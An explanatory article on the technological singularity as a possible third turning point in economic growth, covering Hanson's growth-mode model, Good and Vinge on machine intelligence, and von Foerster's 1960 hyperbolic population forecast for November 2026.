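# The singularity as a predicted third turning point in human growth

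## The two earlier turning points and what a third would mean

Human economic growth has had at least two turning points, each a lasting change to a much faster rate. The first came when people took up farming, beginning about 10,000 years ago, and the second came with the industrial revolution of the past few centuries. Some futurists and economists predict that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring about a third. They often call it the technological singularity, a period in which machines more intelligent than people make technology change too fast to foresee. In 2025 and 2026, several technology leaders said that this period was near or had begun.

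### Farming and industry

Growth here means growth in world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Yearly percentages are awkward to read over very long spans, so writers on the subject mostly use the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in percent, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

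Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, outlined the history of human growth in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). During some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Then a few of these people settled down to farm. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and world product grew at roughly that rate for millennia. Within the past few centuries, world product began doubling about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast as in the farming era.

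In the farming era, most of the extra output went to supporting a larger population, which grew until the average person was again living close to subsistence. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compiled a series of output per head over this period. In his *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), it stands at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, a rise of about 40% in more than eleven thousand years.

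Industry ended the pattern, and wealth began to grow faster than population. In the United States, output per head has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which compounds to roughly a 29-fold rise over two centuries. World output has recently grown a little more slowly than Hanson's round figure suggests. Roodman notes that it doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, which means growth of about 3.7% a year.

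### Estimating output before there were statistics

Nobody in ancient times recorded world product. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for a growing number of later dates, but estimates for earlier years have to start from population. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) explains why population can stand in for output. Under Malthusian conditions, new land, tools and techniques led to more people, while consumption per head stayed near subsistence.

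For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies a population of about 4 million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 to get a world product of $1.6 billion. Between that date and Maddison's figures, Roodman lets income per head rise in step with population. Before 10,000 BCE, income stays at $400, so the output series reflects only changes in population. The claim that the hunting economy doubled every 250,000 years therefore means that the number of people doubled in that time.

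Those numbers are rough. One common estimate, a million people in 300,000 BCE, assumes 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land and about one person per 85 square kilometres. Hanson preferred newer figures, including one of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found an apparent error in the calculation behind that figure, because the stated land area and density multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson's starting figure of about 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence, which bears on how many people were ancestors of those now living, so it may leave out many others who were alive at the time.

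Hunters multiplied hundreds of times more slowly than farmers on either set of population estimates. The older estimates that Roodman kept run from 125,000 people in 1 million BCE to 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE, which implies a doubling time of about 200,000 years.

The finer details of past population growth are less certain. In a population database that climate modellers use, the estimates have a margin of error of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. Published population totals seldom differ by more than 30%, but their compilers copied and adjusted one another's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent estimates.

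Estimates of past income also have problems. Brad De Long, the first economist to carry world product back a million years, found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more output per head. He applied that relationship to prehistory. Roodman objects that it comes from the period when people were escaping the Malthusian pattern. De Long's method also yields a substantial rise in income per head over the first millennium CE, whereas Maddison's later figures show a slight fall. In Roodman's own series, income falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Figures like these can support a claim that growth sped up enormously, but they are much weaker evidence of exactly when or how abruptly it did.

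### Rates, levels and the shape of growth

An invention can raise the level of output without changing its rate of growth. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 200 after 35 years. A one-off gain of 10% at the start raises that to 220, and the economy stays 10% ahead permanently. If the growth rate rises to 4% instead, the economy reaches about 395 after 35 years and nearly 1,560 after 70, compared with 400 after 70 years at 2%. Only a change in the growth rate is a turning point. According to Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, most innovations, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, raised only the level of output.

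The table converts the doubling times of the three eras into yearly growth rates and adds a hypothetical fourth row, with a value close to what Hanson's statistical work suggests for a next era.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% |
| Hypothetical next era | 2 weeks | about 67 million-fold |

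The last figure is the result of doubling every fortnight for a year, or 26 times. By Hanson's count, the economy has also doubled 26 times in the whole human past: nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. One year at that rate would therefore match all the growth since the first hunters. A third turning point would mean change on this scale if it resembled the other two, though it is uncertain whether such a rate could last a year.

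Every row of the table describes exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. If *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is the rate, the yearly increase is *s* × *y*. An economy of size 1 that grows at 1% a year reaches 2 after about 70 years, 4 after 140 and 8 after 210. Each doubling takes the same time, and the economy is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size. The yearly increase becomes *s* × *y*^(1+*B*), with *B* greater than zero, so the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*. If *B* is 1 and the economy again starts at size 1, growing 1% a year, it grows at 2% when it reaches size 2 and at 4% when it reaches size 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next 12.5. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the formula makes the economy infinitely large in year 100. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real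 economy can reach infinite size, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to history has to accept that the formula will fail before that date and explain how it will fail.

Over long periods, a series of exponential eras, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last, is hard to distinguish from a hyperbola, because in both cases growth rates rise with size. But the two patterns lead to different forecasts. If history moves in steps, growth can stay at its present rate for a long time and then jump to another steady rate. If it follows a hyperbola, acceleration is normal, and the two centuries of steady growth per head in the United States need explaining.

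### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In his memorial essay *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and colleague about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long obituary, directly after a description of von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in the remark or present its wording as von Neumann's own.

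The idea of these machines comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

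The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Using an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, Good suggested that the ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though Good was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Good did not estimate a growth rate.

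The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine may make it only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later explained the missing condition by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and below that threshold the process dies down. Yudkowsky (2007) treats the claim that AI will cross the threshold as a strong one, which goes beyond the modest claim that cleverer designers can build cleverer machines. AI doing the work of improving AI is now called recursive self-improvement, and it leads to an intelligence explosion if the loop sustains itself.

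Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his January 1983 article in *Omni*, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay most later writers cite, defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

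Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals, and people could not expect to follow what they did. Vinge listed four routes to such minds: computers, computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also distinguished this idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to concern ordinary progress. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman intelligence would produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

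### Three meanings and one claim

"Singularity" can now mean a jump in the growth rate, a limit to prediction, or runaway machine intelligence. Hanson uses it for a jump in growth, and applies it to farming and industry as well. Vinge defines it in terms of the limit to prediction. Runaway machine intelligence is what Good called an "intelligence explosion."

Any of these could happen without the others. Farming raised the growth rate without machines. A self-improving AI might become far more intelligent than any person and still add little to world product, if growth depended on things that intelligence could not speed up. In Hanson's scenario, growth jumps without runaway self-improvement. Machines that only matched people at most mental tasks would be enough, because factories could produce them much faster than parents can raise and educate children.

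Some versions of the three ideas contradict one another. Yudkowsky makes this point about people who extend today's smooth trends in computing to the end of the century. If minds beyond human understanding arrive before then, those forecasts are worthless, and if those minds speed up research, the forecasts are too slow. Anyone who names a doubling time for the world after the singularity faces the same problem, because they are assuming that at least one economic model will still hold.

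The prediction of a third turning point combines two of the three meanings of "singularity": runaway machine intelligence will cause a jump in the growth rate of world product, on the scale of the jumps that came with farming and industry. For that to be true, AI has to do enough of the work of improving AI for the improvement to sustain itself, the gains have to spread from computing to the rest of the economy, and growth has to stay at the new rate. Neither an investment boom nor a large one-off rise in the level of output would be enough.

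Other numbered schemes with a "third" or "fourth" stage describe smaller changes. In *The Third Wave* (1980), Alvin Toffler placed an information society after the agricultural and industrial ones, but he was classifying societies, and world product grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, while the information society was taking shape. The numbered industrial revolutions, from the first in the eighteenth century to the digital "third" and the twenty-first century's "fourth", all fall within Hanson's single industrial era. Growth did change within that era. In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon finds that the steps by which productivity rises became larger around 1930, as they had around 1650 and 1830.

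Forecasts that liken AI to the industrial revolution can also predict a much smaller increase in growth than Hanson does. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model an "Industrial Revolution-like" AI as their upper bound. In that scenario, output per head grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, against 1.8% without AI, so incomes double in about 17 years instead of 39. Growth would be a little more than twice as fast, whereas the change from farming to industry made it about sixty times as fast.

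## Growth in steps: Robin Hanson's forecast of a faster mode

The estimate that the world economy could come to double every couple of weeks comes from a single statistical exercise in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which went through several versions between 1998 and 2000. The paper describes two million years of history as a short series of growth modes, long periods that each have their own doubling time. Hanson measured how much faster each mode grew than the one before, then worked out what would follow if the next change were of similar size. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over so long a period.

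### Fitting modes to 54 estimates

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, measured by the number of people the output could support at subsistence. Most come from De Long. Only two are older than 10,000 BCE: a population of ten thousand in 2 million BCE and one of half a million, which Hanson dated to 750,000 BCE. Together with the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, they imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years over the earlier interval and 250,000 over the later one. These doubling times agree well, but the agreement depends on the half-million figure that Roodman questioned.

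The simplest way to combine growth modes is to add them. Each mode is an exponential with its own starting size and growth rate. A mode hardly affects the total while it is small, and once it is the largest, the total grows at roughly its rate. Hanson chose the sizes and rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% miss counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950. Four exponentials gave an average error of 1.8%, mostly from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The best hyperbola missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favored the exponentials, since four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

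One of the four modes was hard to interpret. It doubled every 58 years, became the largest in about 1730 and matched no obvious way of life. Hanson concluded that it was there only because addition makes transitions too abrupt, while the change from farming to industry was gradual. He therefore tried a formula in which the abruptness can vary:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function and use it to describe how easily one thing can replace another. Here *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one and *a* is a number estimated by fitting the formula to the data. When *a* is 1, the formula is plain addition. When *a* is very large, the total follows the larger mode, so the switch is instant. As *a* falls towards 0, the transition lengthens without limit.

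The combined economy grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). Suppose that farming grows at 0.08% a year and a new mode at 11%. The new mode's weight then rises from 10% to 90% in about 40 years if *a* is 1, but in more than 400 years if *a* is 0.094.

Hanson's fit gave 0.094 for the arrival of industry and 2.4 for the arrival of farming. He read the high value as a sign that farming replaced hunting, because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques spread to farms. With three modes, this version had as many adjustable numbers as the sum of four exponentials, and its total squared error was 8.5% smaller.

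| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

### Sixty times faster, or 140

World product has recently doubled about every 15 years on Hanson's figures, but the CES fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. These differ because the fit places the present in the middle of a long transition. Industry's weight in the formula was about 45% in 2000, so the economy grew at a little under half of industry's own rate and doubled in about 14 years.

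This gives two figures for the speedup from farming to industry. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 15 makes industry about 60 times as fast, while dividing it by 6.3 makes industry about 140 times as fast. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson rounded these to 60 and 150 and described the higher one as the rate the economy was still slowly approaching. The 6.3 is extrapolated from the curve's shape, since nobody has yet observed a world economy that doubles every six years.

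The 2020 date also makes the labels awkward, because if industry overtook the older mode only then, much of the modern economy outside farming must belong to the older mode. Hanson therefore looked for something that was already growing at the new rate while the whole economy was still growing slowly. Scientific journals fit this description, since their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took roughly a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years. Hanson suggested, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

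### Calculating the next mode

Hanson estimates that farming grew about 240 (2^7.9) times as fast as hunting, and that industry, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, grew about 150 (2^7.2) times as fast as farming. He took a third case from fossils, which show that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 16 times in all, before human populations began to spread. Hunting grew about 160 (2^7.3) times as fast as that. If the next speed-up matched one of these three, the doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) to 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks respectively, using the unrounded factors.

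Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the choice of formula. In the sum of exponentials, the speed-ups range from 2^1.9 to 2^8.1, and the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks, five weeks, a year or four years. An early announcement of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a similarly wide range, from one month to four years. The calculation in the IEEE Spectrum article also mixes the two doubling times for industry. Hanson wrote there that an economy doubling every 15 years would speed up by 60 to 250 times and then double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, while starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years gives roughly the range he stated.

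These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson posted a substantially newer one that October, and its abstract keeps the three modes and the contrast between a sharp farming transition and a smooth industrial one. It describes each mode as a hundred times as fast as its predecessor and puts the next doubling time in "days, not years", where the May abstract had weeks. In May, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but by October wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear.

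To estimate when the faster mode would begin, Hanson assumed that modes last for similar numbers of doublings rather than similar numbers of years. One possible reason is that a faster mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He then asked when industry would have gone through as many doublings as each earlier mode. The answer depends on whether one counts the growth in world product that a mode brought about or the doublings of the mode itself while it was the largest mode.

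| What stays the same | As long as farming | As long as hunting | As long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world product, sum | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Growth in world product, CES | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode itself, CES | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The unidentified 58-year mode gives another date, 1963. Three of the ten dates had therefore passed by the time Hanson published them, including two of the three from his preferred model when he counted growth in world product. They had passed because industry had already multiplied world product by more than either farming or hunting did, although by the model's own definition industry had not fully arrived. The last row is easier to check by hand. Farming lasted about 7.5 of its own doublings, and 7.5 doublings of 6.3 years each after 2020 lead to 2067.

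### A transition with little warning

Hanson also simulated the change, using a doubling time of 2.3 weeks for the new mode and a transition as gradual, in the formula's terms, as the transition to industry. In the simulation, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. An economy growing at 4.7% a year would therefore grow at 5% in 2041, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from 2 million BCE to 2040. The starting year is arbitrary, and other starting years give similar results.

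In the scenario described in the IEEE Spectrum article, world product would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold within another two. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would be even faster. Hanson observed that each earlier transition took less time than the old economy took to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia, when the old doubling time was a quarter of a million years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries, when it was 900 years.

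If that is right, steady growth statistics are almost no help in judging whether a new mode is a few years away, because they would look the same in either case. An observer could instead look for the new mode itself, which under the model should be growing at its own rate on a small scale well before it affects the total. In 1750, for example, they could have found journals doubling every 15 years. The equivalent that Hanson mentioned in 2000 was computer hardware, which had doubled in power every one to two years for decades. That is much faster than the economy grows, but much slower than doubling every fortnight.

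### Why machine intelligence

A growth pattern does not show what causes the growth. Hanson had earlier started from the cause, asking in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) what a technology would have to do to produce explosive growth. He concluded that no single technology was likely to do this, but that the gradual accumulation of all technologies might in about a century and a half.

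In Hanson's model, people use capital, which includes skills as well as machines, either to make things for consumption or to make more capital. The larger the fraction *f* that makes more capital, the faster the economy grows. Investors want higher returns when they expect to be richer later, and they keep only part of what their investments yield, because other people copy their improvements. Hanson assumes they keep half, a figure he admits is arbitrary. With his values for impatience, attitudes to risk and population growth, total growth is then 1.6% × *f* / (0.5 − *f*).

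For 1995, Hanson put *f* at 34%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. The formula gives 14% at an *f* of 45%, and 78% at 49%. As *f* approaches one half, growth rises without limit. Hanson estimated that the world was 13% of the way to that point in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, it would reach 100% around 2150. The trend is uncertain because the 1750 figure is based on two countries and uses an estimate of growth per head that Hanson called very crude.

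A new technology could bring the date forward only if it raised the return on the least profitable investment that people still think worth making. To do that, it has to be useful almost everywhere. Otherwise, a task that it cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck and limits growth in everything that depends on it. Hanson's example was that making electricity almost free to generate would help the economy little at first, because most of the price of electricity pays for transporting it.

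Ten years later, the IEEE Spectrum article proposed that machines able to replace most human labour might meet the condition. Human time and attention go into everything, and wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect almost every investment at once. Farming, mining, energy and transport, by contrast, were each too small a part of a rich economy to change its growth rate. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output.

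Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without this effect. To explain why the next step would differ, Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. So far the sea had covered a little land at a time, which had usually raised the value of the work left to people. If machines came close to human ability in all tasks, the sea would reach a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a vast number of jobs.

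Hanson thought that manufacturing machine workers quickly could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also start to fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. These are plausible reasons for a large increase, but Hanson does not calculate a 60-fold increase from them in the article. In the formal models of machine intelligence he cites, doubling times fall "to a year or so, or even much less".

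Hanson also had in mind machines unlike today's AI. He thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain cell by cell and running a model of it on a computer. He was also less confident than the published article made him sound. It opens with a change he expects to be "more dramatic" than farming or industry. Hanson later wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that the last draft he sent the magazine said only that such a change "may" come and would be just as dramatic as those two.

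### Testing the pattern

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900 and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. World product in his series rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020, though it found almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates. The test also counts against the forecast of a two-week doubling time in the next mode, because that forecast comes from the CES version. The more accurate sum of exponentials allows a doubling time anywhere between a few weeks and four years.

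Hanson's fitted CES formula overpredicts growth since 2000. It has growth still speeding up, with world product rising about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures world product only doubled. Part of the difference comes from the way De Long measured output. De Long (1998) judged that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and therefore "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per head since then by four. Adding a proportionate share of that adjustment to the recent figures brings the rise to about 2.3-fold, still well short of the formula's prediction.

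The fourfold factor also affects the forecast dates, because it adds two doublings to the industrial era. Without it, world product would have doubled about 7.2 times under industry by 2000, instead of 9.2. That is fewer than the 7.6 doublings under farming or the 8.9 under hunting, so the next transition would not have been overdue. When Hanson circulated a draft on a mailing list in 2000, the programmer Hal Finney was alarmed to learn of the factor. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he called product quality "awfully subjective" and wondered whether estimates over such periods meant anything. Hanson's draft did compare the results with those from a version of De Long's series that leaves the factor out.

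Ben Garfinkel discusses a bigger problem, the estimates of prehistoric output, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The average error of 1.7% measures only how closely the curve fits the estimates, which could themselves be wrong. When Hanson later tested the growth-mode idea on his blog, one reader asked whether the people who made the estimates had assumed exponential growth, which would make the fit partly circular. Another wished that Hanson would announce his tests before seeing the data.

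Even with better data, there would be very few transitions to extrapolate from. The economy has been through two, and adding the step from brain growth to hunting is doubtful because it compares brain size with numbers of people. Applying the method in the farming era, with hunting as the only guide, gives some idea of how far one precedent can mislead. A jump as large as the one from hunting to farming would have meant a next doubling time of 3.7 years. That is fairly close to Hanson's 6.3 years, but four times as fast as the 15 years actually observed. If the farming era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, it would have continued until about the year 3200.

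Two precedents can also support quite different rules. *Singularity, part 2*, an essay on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, accepts that a jump is coming but doubts that it will be as large as Hanson predicts. If every jump were about equally large, ever-shorter modes would make growth infinite by a fixed date, which the essay considers implausible. The jumps might instead shrink, from 250-fold to 60-fold to 15-fold. The doubling time would then fall from 15 years to one, close to the pace of improvement in computers, probably at some point between the 2020s and the 2040s. This forecast is no firmer than Hanson's, because it depends on the estimate of industry's doubling time. If that is really 6.3 years rather than 15, the jumps shrink much less, from about 246-fold to 144-fold, and the same rule leads to a doubling time of about four weeks.

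The forecaster also has freedom in choosing what counts as a mode. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson allowed that the growth of the universe before animal life might be another era, which would make the coming change the fifth of its kind instead of the third. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that growth has followed one accelerating curve instead of separate modes.

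Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes. Even a slow new mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would be over in forty years, and he thought growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades of the change. To the objection that his forecast was strange, he answered that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. On the scarcity of precedents, the IEEE Spectrum article concedes that it would be foolish to expect with confidence that every pattern will continue, but argues that it would also be foolish to ignore the few that exist. That is a fair defence of taking a faster mode seriously, but it gives much weaker support to a doubling time of two weeks, which requires the CES formula, the unobserved 6.3-year rate and the assumption of constant jump size all to be right.

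### Hanson's view in 2026

Hanson has become less hopeful that the change will come soon, while many others have come to expect that it will. In an interview from about 2026, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he still described AI as a successor to people, as farmers were to foragers and industrialists were to farmers. But he said that in the last few years he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future of brain emulations in his book *The Age of Em* would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He gave emulation at least a 1% chance of being the first kind of human-level AI, and called that chance substantial.

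He had doubted a rapid arrival before this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. Since nobody knew how much research remained, he saw no good reason to think human-level AI was five years away. Another interview, listed without a date on The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* page, covers topics including human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries.

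The idea of a pause comes from falling birth rates. In El Podcast's *What Happens When No One Has Kids Anymore?*, Hanson discusses how shrinking populations could bring less innovation and a smaller world economy. In his growth-mode paper, he suggested that the size of the economy might trigger each new mode. If it does, an economy that stops growing before machines can replace most workers would delay the next mode, perhaps for a very long time.

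## Growth as one accelerating curve: from von Foerster to Roodman

Hanson's model treats farming and industry as breaks between long periods of steady growth. Other researchers have fitted much the same history with a single smooth curve. In their view, growth has always tended to speed up because a larger population or economy improves its technology faster, and the two turning points are only the stretches where the acceleration is easiest to see. One short equation describes the whole process, but it reaches infinity on a definite date, and the most famous date predicted this way, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

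### Deriving the curve

Suppose that every person has the same small chance of thinking up a useful technique, and that anyone can copy a technique once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many improvements a year. Suppose also that better techniques feed more people, and that population soon rises to the number it is possible to feed. The percentage growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population itself. If *N* is the number of people and *a* is a constant, the growth rate is *aN*, and the yearly increase is that rate times *N*:

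dN/dt = aN²

Dividing both sides by *N*² leaves *a* on the right and, on the left, the speed at which 1/*N* is falling. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *a*, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on some date, *t*₀, and at an earlier date *t* it still has *a*(*t*₀ − *t*) to go. Therefore 1/*N* = *a*(*t*₀ − *t*), or, with *C* standing for 1/*a*,

N = C/(t₀ − t)

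As *t* approaches *t*₀, the denominator approaches zero and *N* grows without limit. The population doubles whenever the time left until *t*₀ halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left. Plotting 1/*N* against time shows whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight line that falls to zero, while exponential growth gives a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero.

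### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed in *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science*, that people are different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot coordinate have to compete with one another, but people can form larger and larger coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then make life easier for each person.

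Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his colleagues let the growth rate rise with the population raised to the power 1/*k*, which gives the formula *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*. They estimated all three constants from data instead of assuming the simple hyperbola, in which *k* is exactly 1. For this they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding any that seemed to have been copied from the others.

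The best fit had a *k* of 0.990 ± 0.009, close to that of a simple hyperbola. *K* was 179 billion, and *t*₀ was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, or mid-November 2026. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, though they did not show the calculation.

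They also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the usual estimates, but it puts the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So the formula must fail at some point in the past as well as in the future.

The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of three years with the approximate real population.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Error of the formula |
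|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 1987 | 4.66 billion | 5.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2016 | 16.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 125% too high |

For more than three decades, the forecast underestimated world population. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was accurate, since there were more people in 1987 than the formula predicted.

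By then, however, population was already growing more slowly than the formula predicted. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 2.5% in 1987 and 9% in 2016. Real growth was about 2% in the 1960s and then declined, falling below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. Population was far enough above the curve by then to stay above it for roughly another twenty years. A total can keep matching an accelerating curve long after its own growth has stopped accelerating, so a close match in population size is poor evidence that the process behind the curve is still at work.

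### What people wrote when the date came

The formula gave a population of about 205 billion for 1 January 2026. The real figure that autumn was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Most of those who wrote about the anniversary agreed that the forecast began to fail in the 1990s. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that it had worked until that decade. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said that its accuracy began to falter around 1993.

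Later readers differed over whether von Foerster had meant his prediction seriously. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back on the paper in *Science* in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, who studies complex systems and had discussed the paper with von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that Birchenall had described the model, its successes and its eventual failure, but had missed the joke. He recalls that von Foerster meant the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that adapts, and as a plea to act on population growth before limited resources made action unavoidable.

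At least the day was probably a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that a margin of error of five and a half years either way was too wide to name a day. But the joke was hard to detect in 1960. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest man to predict human extinction and called his equations "earnest and scholarly".

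For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's archive but could not determine what he intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He and his co-authors first planned to write that humanity would "choke", then decided that it would be "squeezed to death". He was fooled himself when he wrote a withering answer to a letter in *Science* and learned only just before publication that the letter was a joke.

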